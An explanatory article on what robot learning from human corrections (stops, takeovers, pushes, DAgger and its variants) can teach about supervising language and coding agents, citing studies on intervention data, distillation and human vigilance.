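# What robots that learn from human corrections can teach about overseeing language agents

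## What counts as a correction, for a robot and for a language agent?

A correction is anything a person does, during or after a machine's attempt at a task, to change what the machine does. In robotics, this includes hitting a stop button, taking over the controls, pushing on a moving arm, telling the robot what to do differently, and scoring its performance. Roboticists have spent about fifteen years building systems that learn from such corrections. A language agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and reading the results. People now supervise these agents in much the same ways. For example, programmers interrupt an agent, rewrite the code it writes, approve or refuse its commands, and send it new instructions partway through a task.

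Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, describe a physical correction as a decision to step in plus a change to the robot's motion. The decision and the change carry different information. A learner might infer from a correction that something is wrong, when it went wrong, what to do instead, or why, but few corrections supply all four.

### Policies, trajectories and ways of learning

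A policy is the rule a machine uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In current robots it is usually a trained neural network, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In a language agent, the policy is the language model, which reads the conversation so far and produces the next tool call.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) also applies these terms to agents that browse the web, where each observation is a screenshot and a structured description of the page.

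Imitation learning trains a policy from examples of someone doing the task. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to match the expert's action in each situation in the examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that this method assumes the expert acts optimally. Behaviour cloning also suffers from covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the examples and those that the policy's own mistakes lead it into.

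In reinforcement learning, the machine acts, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to supply the reward function, which can be difficult. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, point out that a program can compute a robot's distance from an object but needs other evidence to judge whether a cup is clean.

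A further approach, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts it, with behaviour cloning, as one of the two main approaches to imitation learning. It matters here because many robots that learn from corrections are trying to estimate the person's objective, meaning what the person wants from the task. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the objective as

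reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

where φ is a list of measurable features of the robot's behaviour, θ is a list of weights saying how much each feature matters, and u is the force the person applies. The last term, scaled by a constant λ, reflects the fact that people would rather not have to push the robot at all. Only the person knows θ.

### A mug and a repository

Losey and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that carried a cup over a laptop on the way to its destination. Suppose the cup is a full mug of coffee and its owner is sitting beside it. The arm is following its instructions, which did not mention the laptop.

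Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and the record of changes to them. The agent is to remove unused files, make the names consistent and keep the tests passing. Partway through, it starts to delete a directory of old configuration files. No code in the project refers to them, but the company's deployment system reads them every night. Here too, the machine is doing roughly what the person asked, and the person has noticed a problem that the request didn't mention.

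### What each kind of correction reveals

A person can correct a robot by hitting its emergency stop, or a language agent by pressing the interrupt key. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes precisely what a learner can infer from this. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug over a laptop, and the laptop's owner can either stop it or do nothing. Stopping produces the trajectory so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing produces the trajectory the robot was about to complete. If the owner stops the robot and has chosen sensibly, the learner can infer only that the halted trajectory scores at least as well on the owner's objective as the completed one. It can't tell from the stop whether the problem was the laptop, the tilt of the mug or the speed of the arm, or what route would have been better.

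In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of feedback teach a learner. In a simulated grid world with an idealised teacher, they gave the learner five pieces of feedback, all of one kind, and calculated how many possible objectives remained. Full demonstrations left the fewest and emergency stops the most, because a stop only compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself. In another simulated world, which contained lava, stops taught more than comparisons between randomly chosen trajectories, because they clustered just before the robot entered the lava. A stop is therefore most useful when one danger outweighs everything else, as it may with hot coffee above a keyboard.

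The timing of a stop or takeover is only a rough guide to which action was at fault. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The supervisors tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, so the faulty action could have come some time earlier.

Stopping a machine and taking control of it are both interventions, meaning corrections made while the task is running. Robot operators usually take over by remote control (teleoperation). *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes the procedure for a robot hand. The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. An operator who expects a failure picks a moment within those five seconds, the robot returns to it, and a display helps the operator match the robot's pose. Control of the hand then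 shifts gradually to the operator over two seconds, so that the fingers do not jerk, and the operator finishes the task.

When the operator's actions are recorded for training, they form a corrective demonstration, which is an example of what to do from a situation the robot itself reached. In the mug example, the demonstration would be a path around the laptop. For the language agent, the programmer might restore the deleted directory, remove the files that really are unused, and hand the rest of the job back to the agent.

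A takeover, unlike a stop, shows what the person wanted the machine to do instead, but the reason can still be unclear. The path around the laptop may also be longer, lower and farther from the person, and any of those might have been the reason for the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's actions during takeovers were often worse than ordinary demonstrations of the same task. A takeover also does not always mean that the machine made a mistake. In a study by Guo and colleagues, 20 people working with a web agent stepped in to fix errors, to express preferences they had not thought to mention, and to get past things the agent handled badly, such as drop-down menus and captchas.

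A person beside the robot can nudge its arm sideways as it moves, without taking over. In the model that Losey and colleagues use, the sum of the person's force and the motors' force moves the arm. A push shows which direction would be an improvement at that moment. It may also include unintended motion. For example, someone who pulls the mug towards the table can accidentally tilt it.

The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is an edit to its work. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions where the agent wrote at least some of the final code, developers deleted about 30% of what the agent produced before saving the result to the project. An edit shows exactly which characters changed, but it can mix purposes, as when a programmer fixes a bug and renames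 a variable in passing. Unlike a push, an edit does not add to the agent's action. Guo and colleagues model every step on a web page as taken by either the agent or the human, so the two alternate. Shared autonomy, the roboticists' term for arrangements in which both determine each action, is more natural for a moving arm.

A spoken or written correction can give a reason that still applies when the situation changes. "Keep the mug away from the laptop" would apply even if the laptop were somewhere else, and "leave the configuration directory alone, the deployment system needs it" gives a language agent the same kind of reason. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a spoken or written reason with a takeover because each covers a weakness of the other. The moment of takeover marks the context, the person's movements show a better way to continue, and the words identify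 the property that mattered. Words alone do not tell a robot arm how to move, and a robot can follow them literally without doing anything useful. Jeon and colleagues observe that a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving.

Most corrections of coding agents are messages. In the SWE-chat sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In about 46%, they sent a message correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A language model classified the turns, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical. Messages can also change the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, tests how agents respond when users add to, revise or retract a request.

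Many messages do not point to an error. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), users supervised a team of coding agents entirely by message and intervened 29 times across six programs. Ten of those messages clarified what the task required, seven clarified how the agents should work, and six dealt with an agent that had gone off track. A learner that treated every message as evidence of a bad action would have been wrong more than half the time.

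**Rating and approving.** After the mug has landed, its owner might give the robot two stars out of five. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, note that such ratings are easy to give but often too vague to guide improvement, and that different people may rate the same behaviour differently. Jeon and colleagues add that people tend to rate a robot against what they expected of it, so a low rating may mean that the person expected a lot.

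Approval and refusal are judgments too, but they can come before the action. A coding agent may have to ask permission before it runs a command that deletes files. If the programmer refuses, the files remain, and the agent learns that the action was unacceptable but not what to do instead. A person can also judge a robot's next movement in advance if the robot displays it. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the robot's policy keeps proposing movements while a person is in control, and the person lets go once the displayed movement looks acceptable, which counts as approval. Proposals that the person did not accept become examples of what to avoid, paired with what happened instead.

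A person's choice between these kinds of correction is also informative. Someone who hits the emergency stop could have nudged the arm or said something instead, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that a learner should consider the options the person passed over.

### How far the two cases match

| Robot | Language agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| State of the body and surroundings | Conversation history, including tool results | The history is a record. Files and servers can change without any trace in it. |
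| Motor command | Tool call | One tool call can delete a whole directory; one motor command moves a joint slightly. The agent can wait between calls, but an arm holding a mug cannot simply let go. |
| Trajectory | Session log | Close, although work the person does in another program may be missing from the log. |
| Teleoperator | User | A teleoperator watches and drives the same body. A user often set the task, may look only at the end, and works with different tools. |
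| Emergency stop | Interrupt key | Programs that the agent has already started may keep running. |
| Push on the arm | Edit to a file | A push changes the movement under way. An edit changes the product. |

### Fixing this attempt and training for the next

People correct a machine to fix its current attempt and to improve its later ones, and a system can support one use without the other. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of shared control, where a user can temporarily correct the robot's motion but the robot learns nothing from the correction.

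Losey and colleagues compared two responses to a push. One robot gave way and then returned to its original plan, which is the standard approach. The other used the push to revise its estimate of the person's objective and replanned the rest of the movement. Ten people worked with both robots on three household tasks, including the laptop one. They spent less time and force correcting the robot that learned, and rated its understanding of their wishes at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the "correct" behaviour themselves and shown it to the participants beforehand, so the study did not test whether the robot could learn participants' own preferences.

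Even the better robot in that experiment was changing its behaviour within a single attempt, which Gao and colleagues distinguish from training. Training changes a machine's parameters, the numbers inside its network. While those parameters stay fixed, new observations can still change the machine's next action, and memory can carry a record into later tasks.

In the robot-hand system, the two uses can diverge within a single takeover. For safety, the robot spends the two-second handover executing a blend of its last command and the operator's. The training data record only the operator's command, because that is what the policy should learn to produce. After each round of collection, the researchers add the corrections to the dataset and retrain the policy from its original starting point.

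The programmer's message about the configuration directory enters the coding agent's conversation history and can influence every later step of that session, but it does not change the model. In a new session, the agent may delete the directory again unless the programmer has saved the rule in a file of standing instructions or a developer has trained a later model on the log.

Language models also learn from people, but usually in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare complete responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, note that feedback on whole responses is simple to collect, but that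 it is hard to work out from it which part of a long output made it good or bad. A low mark for the whole tidying job would cover perhaps a hundred tool calls, most of them harmless. The programmer who interrupts at the deletion narrows the search for the mistake to a few calls, and may do so in time to save the files.

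## Why correct a learner's own attempts instead of showing it good examples?

A coding agent trained only on recordings of skilled programmers tidying repositories would learn how to continue when everything has gone well so far. Skilled programmers seldom delete a directory that the deployment system needs, so the recordings would contain hardly any examples of someone noticing such a deletion and undoing it.

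*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this weakness in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and the researchers trained a simple controller to copy the steering. Training it on more laps did not make it fall off less often. The laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learner often ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck.

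Both failures came from covariate shift: the learners' own errors took them to places that the expert's examples did not cover.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps, each step can cost between 0 and 1, and a learner trained by behaviour cloning picks the wrong action with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The chance of at least one slip along the expert's path is then at most T × ε. After a slip the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar and act badly until the end, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives the bound that Ross and colleagues start from:

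learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the chance of a slip is at most 0.5 and a slip can add at most 50 to the loss, so the expected loss is at most 25. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound. A learner reaches the bound only if all its errors fall on the first step. If the errors were spread evenly and the learner never recovered from the first one, the expected loss would be about 11.

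Now suppose the learner has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself. That rate already covers the places where its slips lead, so there is no unfamiliar territory left to allow for. The learner makes T × ε wrong actions on average, and each has a limited price. Call that price u: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert took over straight afterwards. The bound becomes:

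learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε

If u is 1, the same 1% over 50 steps gives a bound of 0.5 instead of 25. If the expert typically needs five steps to correct a slip, u is about 5 and the bound is 2.5. If one slip can ruin the whole attempt, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 25 again. Training on the learner's own situations therefore helps most when mistakes can be undone, as when a robot arm drifts slightly towards the laptop, rather than when they can't, as when it spills the coffee.

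The comparison also slightly favors the second bound because it assumes the same 1% error rate for both. A learner's own situations are more varied than an expert's, so 1% may be harder to reach in them.

### DAgger

Data from situations that the learner itself reached are called on-policy data. Ross and colleagues' method for collecting and using them is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

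1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy attempts the task. In early rounds the expert's action can replace the policy's at random moments, with a probability that shrinks from round to round, so that a poor policy does not spend the whole attempt somewhere useless.
3. For every situation that came up, the expert names the action they would have taken.
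4. The researchers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

After 15 rounds, each adding one lap of new data, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the kart track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy's distance stopped improving as the expert data grew. DAgger's learner, by contrast, eventually got stuck against obstacles during training, received labels for that situation and learned to get free. The best DAgger policy travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

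Later theory has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra prove that the total error of behaviour cloning can also grow in proportion to T instead of T². The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the learner must use one network for all steps that can represent the expert's policy exactly. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Under these conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger have no general advantage without further assumptions about the policies. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did no worse on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods to help in practice, and consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain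 why.

An older experiment supports their conclusion. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested both approaches on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. When the learner was a simple linear classifier that could not reproduce the expert's policy, DAgger did better. When it was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both approaches matched the expert with the same amount of data. The case for DAgger is therefore strongest when the learner cannot fully reproduce the expert, which is probably true of a small language model trained on the work of a much larger one.

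### Why people find it hard to label without steering

DAgger's third step is easy for a planning program but awkward for a person, who has to say what they would have done at each moment without doing it or seeing the result. Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's attempts by watching a half-speed video and marking the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and policies trained with the labels succeeded about 40% of the time.

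Poor labels were part of the problem. Five of the students drove the robot again and then tried to reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. The correlation between their original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The robot's attempts also took it into positions that required complicated recoveries, such as backing up or changing direction quickly, which were harder to learn.

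Laskey and colleagues illustrate a further risk with a car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. If an early policy takes the muddy road, most of the new labels will be about driving through mud. The policy may learn to agree with the expert nearly everywhere on that road but still choose it at the fork. They prove, for a deliberately simple task, that DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies even with unlimited data, while copying demonstrations finds the better one.

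Labelling is also slow. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that if a robot receives 20 commands a second, a person has to label 600 situations for each attempt at a 30-second task.

### Letting the person take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, attribute the poor labels to the person's lack of control. People steer by watching how the machine responds, which they can't do if it ignores their input. If control switches rapidly between person and policy, as in DAgger's mixed rounds, the steering seems to lag, and drivers and pilots tend to overcorrect. Letting a partly trained policy drive is also a safety risk.

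The "HG" stands for "human-gated", which means that the human expert decides when to take control. The policy drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take the wheel, bring the car back to a safe one and return control to the policy. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data. So instead of labelling every situation, the expert demonstrates corrections only where they think one is needed.

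Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the learner had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart, first in a simulator and then in a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled moments of human driving and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On the real car, the policy trained only by behaviour cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle in about a kilometre. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was. With so few events the differences could be luck, and Kelly and colleagues present them only as a reason to test further.

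In the simulator, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose policies became erratic in the later rounds, when the person had control less of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels, though they did not test this separately. Their own method, HG-DAgger, requires an expert who can see danger coming and react in time.

### Giving corrections more weight

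HG-DAgger discards everything the machine did between takeovers. Mandlekar and colleagues found that this wastes useful data in manipulation tasks, which often have bottlenecks that require a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. A policy retrained without its own earlier actions can change a lot between rounds and then make new mistakes that nobody has corrected.

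Intervention-weighted regression keeps the robot's actions and the person's in separate collections and trains on equal amounts from each. If a tenth of the recorded steps came from the person taking over, each of those steps counts nine times as much as one of the robot's. With the extra weight, the policy learns how to get through the bottlenecks, while training on the robot's own steps keeps the new policy close to the old one.

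Operators supervised a simulated arm through a web browser and controlled it with a smartphone. They began with 30 demonstrations of each task, then roughly doubled the human data with either takeovers or more complete demonstrations. One person supervised the threading task, in which the arm puts a rod through a ring, and three people supervised the coffee task.

| Training data | Threading | Coffee machine |
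|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only, as in HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot's actions in equal amounts | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, neither takeovers alone nor takeovers mixed with the robot's actions without the extra weight did better than an equal quantity of ordinary demonstrations. The unweighted mix succeeded 74.7% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the weighting. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the data collected for HG-DAgger, success rose to 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. Collecting takeovers over repeated rounds mattered less than the reasoning behind DAgger would suggest. Gathering them all in a single round made no significant difference on threading and lowered success on coffee by about 7%.

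*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) refined the weighting in a system called Sirius, which keeps learning while the robot works. Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: original demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot actions, and robot actions just before a takeover. Each step's weight is its class's intended share of training divided by that class's actual share of the data. Takeovers should make up half of training, so if they are 10% of the data, each of their steps has a weight of 5. Demonstrations keep the same share in training as they have in the data. The 15 actions before each takeover have a weight of zero, because the operator needed about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong during that time.

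Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two real ones. The policies got worse when Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of any one class. They also got worse when the takeovers' share was raised or lowered from a half, which suggests that a learner can also see too much correction and too little normal work. Liu and colleagues then limited the memory to 500 trajectories, throwing out those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on all the trajectories, which numbered more than 3,000 in one task.

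The operators had less to do as the rounds went on, but each task had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly. Other systems let the robot signal when it needs help. One of them, *ARMADA* (2025), detects failures automatically. Over two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA's rate started higher and so had more room to drop.

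### The same idea tried on language agents

A robot arm that has returned to its path usually sees much the same camera image as if it had never strayed. A language agent, however, reads its whole history before each action, including its own reasoning and tool calls. If it deletes a configuration directory and then restores it, the deletion and the reasoning behind it remain in that history. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, point out that covariate shift can therefore arise in the agent's own output as well as in the files it is changing.

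Researchers measured how far small models drift from the expert model they learned to copy. They converted the histories of coding agents into lists of numbers that represent their content, then compared the small models' histories with the expert's. The histories became slightly more similar until about turn 10, diverged sharply until about turn 30, and kept drifting apart after that.

Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, lets the student model start a programming task and an expert model finish it. The switch comes at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the history in its own format, with no sign that another model wrote it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, then the expert found it, fixed it and submitted the result. DAgger collects only one expert action at a time, so it produces no finished expert attempt to check. Because the expert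 finishes each attempt here, Lauffer and colleagues could run the project's tests and keep only the successful ones.

They also kept the student's turns in the history that the model reads during training, but did not train the model to produce them. This masking serves the same purpose as the zero weight in Sirius, although it covers everything the student did and not just the last few steps. They removed any trajectory in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. Some of these trajectories had ended in a correct solution, so the tests had not filtered them out.

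Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller student learned from a 32-billion-parameter expert model, and the larger one learned from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the relative gains over ordinary imitation were 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. The larger student solved 39.0% of the problems after training on 961 corrections and 961 complete expert attempts, compared with 34.4% after training on 2,000 expert attempts alone and 36.0% after 3,000. Good examples were still useful, since the best result, 40.0%, came from combining 961 corrections with 2,000 expert attempts.

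Removing the precautions usually hurt performance. Without masking, the larger student solved 31.8%, barely more than its 31.2% before this training. Without the loop filter, it solved 36.4%. Lauffer and colleagues tested the smaller student on a different problem set, SWE-bench Lite, where it did just as well without masking. Without the filter, which had removed only about 8% of its trajectories, it fell from 17% to 11%, below its starting point of 13.3%.

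Having the expert take over partway through is more like a person taking over from a robot than like DAgger's labelling. But the switch is timed at random, so its timing doesn't indicate whether the student had gone wrong. The student seemed to learn slightly more from later switches, but the difference between the earliest and latest groups was eight problems out of 500.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, a teacher model reads the history and proposes an action. Either the teacher's action or the student's is then chosen at random and carried out, and the probability of choosing the teacher's shrinks towards zero from round to round. In both cases, the training data pair the history with the teacher's action, and the student learns to produce that action token by token (a token is a word or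 part of a word). Kelly and colleagues blamed such frequent switching of control for bad steering by human drivers. That objection does not apply to a language model, which reads the history afresh each turn and has no steering wheel that could seem to lag.

The students had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion. Li and colleagues compared their method with three others. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful attempts. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the final results of several attempts at the same task. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student's own output token by token. They also tried a variant of their method in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. This resembles on-policy expert corrections, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns. The table shows the share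 of SWE-bench Verified problems that each student solved, out of the 466 that would run on their system.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 problems for the smaller student and 17 for the larger. On a separate set of 100 tasks, it was only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. The comparison with reinforcement learning (GRPO) is the least balanced, because GRPO used 293 training tasks while the other methods used a pool of 2,338.

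Li and colleagues also tested whether covariate shift explained the difference. They let the smaller student work on 100 tasks and measured how far its choices differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the gap first shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10, then grew to about 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is the pattern the theory predicts when a learner practises only on situations somebody else reached.

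In both studies the corrector was a stronger language model. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could fill the role, but neither team tried it, and a person would differ in ways that matter to the method. Coding tasks can run to 80 turns, and a programmer would step in a few times, at moments they chose, rather than write out the right command for every turn. The students were also small compared with the agents that people now supervise, and a more capable student might gain less from a teacher.

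Both studies defined success as passing the project's tests, which doesn't measure safety. The agent that deleted the configuration directory could still have passed every test, because no code in the project refers to those files. If the teacher had been just as careless with files the tests don't cover, the student would have learned to be careless with them too.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, ordinarily using text that the larger model wrote. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the drawback of the ordinary kind in much the same terms as the roboticists do. The student learns in contexts that the teacher often encounters, rather than those it often encounters itself. The robotics work directly influenced this research. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), subtitled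 "Learning from Self-Generated Mistakes", cites HG-DAgger. The developers of the Chinese model families Qwen3 and GLM-5 now use on-policy distillation.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole attempt itself. For each token, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This covers the same situations DAgger would collect if the teacher never took a turn, but DAgger gives the student the teacher's action to copy, while on-policy distillation grades what the student wrote. On-policy expert corrections train the student only on what the expert did next, not on the student's own turns.

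In on-policy distillation the teacher never acts, so a weak student may fail early and leave the teacher to grade an attempt that can no longer succeed. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when their 4-billion-parameter student, after about 3,000 training samples, scored 20% on a subset of 100 problems with DAgger but 13% with on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a useful teacher needs more than a higher score. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

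The technique also needs the teacher's probability for every token, which the companies behind many commercial models do not provide and a person cannot. But a programmer can tell the agent which command would have been better, or type it themselves, and DAgger and the methods derived from it can learn from that.

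## Who should decide when a person steps in?

A programmer can offer a coding agent a better command only after noticing that it is about to run a bad one. Roboticists use the word "gate" for whatever decides when control passes to a person. In HG-DAgger, the person is the gate. Other systems leave the decision to the learner, which asks for help when its own scores predict trouble, or to a separate automatic reviewer that checks its actions.

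### The person decides

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s, when Mackworth tested how well radar operators noticed rare signals. People get worse at it the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, which applies this research to partially automated driving, reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. The decline is more likely when events are rare and the task is undemanding, so a machine that seldom fails is harder to supervise well.

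Many cars can now steer and brake by themselves, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. Drivers who supervise such a car with their hands off the wheel look around more and watch the centre of the road less, according to research cited in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not ensure that they will step in when needed. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag straight ahead. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility.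 The researchers concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act.

People also need time to take over. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulated car whose automation reached its limits in a bend. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they had to move their hands back to the wheel, and all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. The operators who supervised Sirius were similarly slow to step in.

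A car can sometimes warn the driver that it is about to need help. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* uses the term "silent failure" for cases where the car does not detect its own failure and the driver has to notice it without a warning. The coding agent that deletes the configuration directory also fails silently, because it has no sign that anything is wrong and so has nothing to report.

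Unlike a moving car, a coding agent can wait while a person decides. In early 2026, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action by default, although users could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's supervision changed with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

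Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. They may also have learned to recognise when they are needed.

The same figures could also reflect less supervision. Someone who switches off approvals can no longer refuse an action in advance, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. If the agent does more in each turn when it doesn't stop for approval, users could be interrupting more often per turn but less often per action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

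Anthropic's model Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Researchers would need to know how many mistakes users failed to interrupt to choose between the two readings, and Anthropic did not measure this. A fall in interventions is not necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

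Averages also hide large differences between people. Guo and colleagues asked each of their 20 participants to do ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing with a web agent. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories. They grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they then did themselves, how late they did it and whether they gave control back. This produced four styles of supervision:

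- **Hands-off** users almost never stepped in.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and did a lot of the work, passing control back and forth.
- **Collaborative** users made short, early interventions and consistently returned control to the agent.

A hands-off user's silence therefore says little about whether the agent was doing well.

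### The learner decides

If the learner asks for help, the person can do something else in the meantime. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from a formula for the burden that this places on the person:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times control passes to the person in one attempt, L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes each time. If switching is slow, a few long interventions take less time in total than many short ones.

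ThriftyDAgger gives each situation two scores, the first of which measures novelty. The system trains several versions of the policy on different random samples of the person's data. The actions these versions propose tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the novelty score is the variance of those actions.

A robot can also fail in a familiar situation. In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and lower it over a cylinder. The ring can jam against the cylinder's side even if the robot has seen that part of the task many times. The second score, risk, covers such cases. A separate network estimates Q, the probability that the robot will reach its goal if it carries on, with later success counting for less. The risk is 1 − Q.

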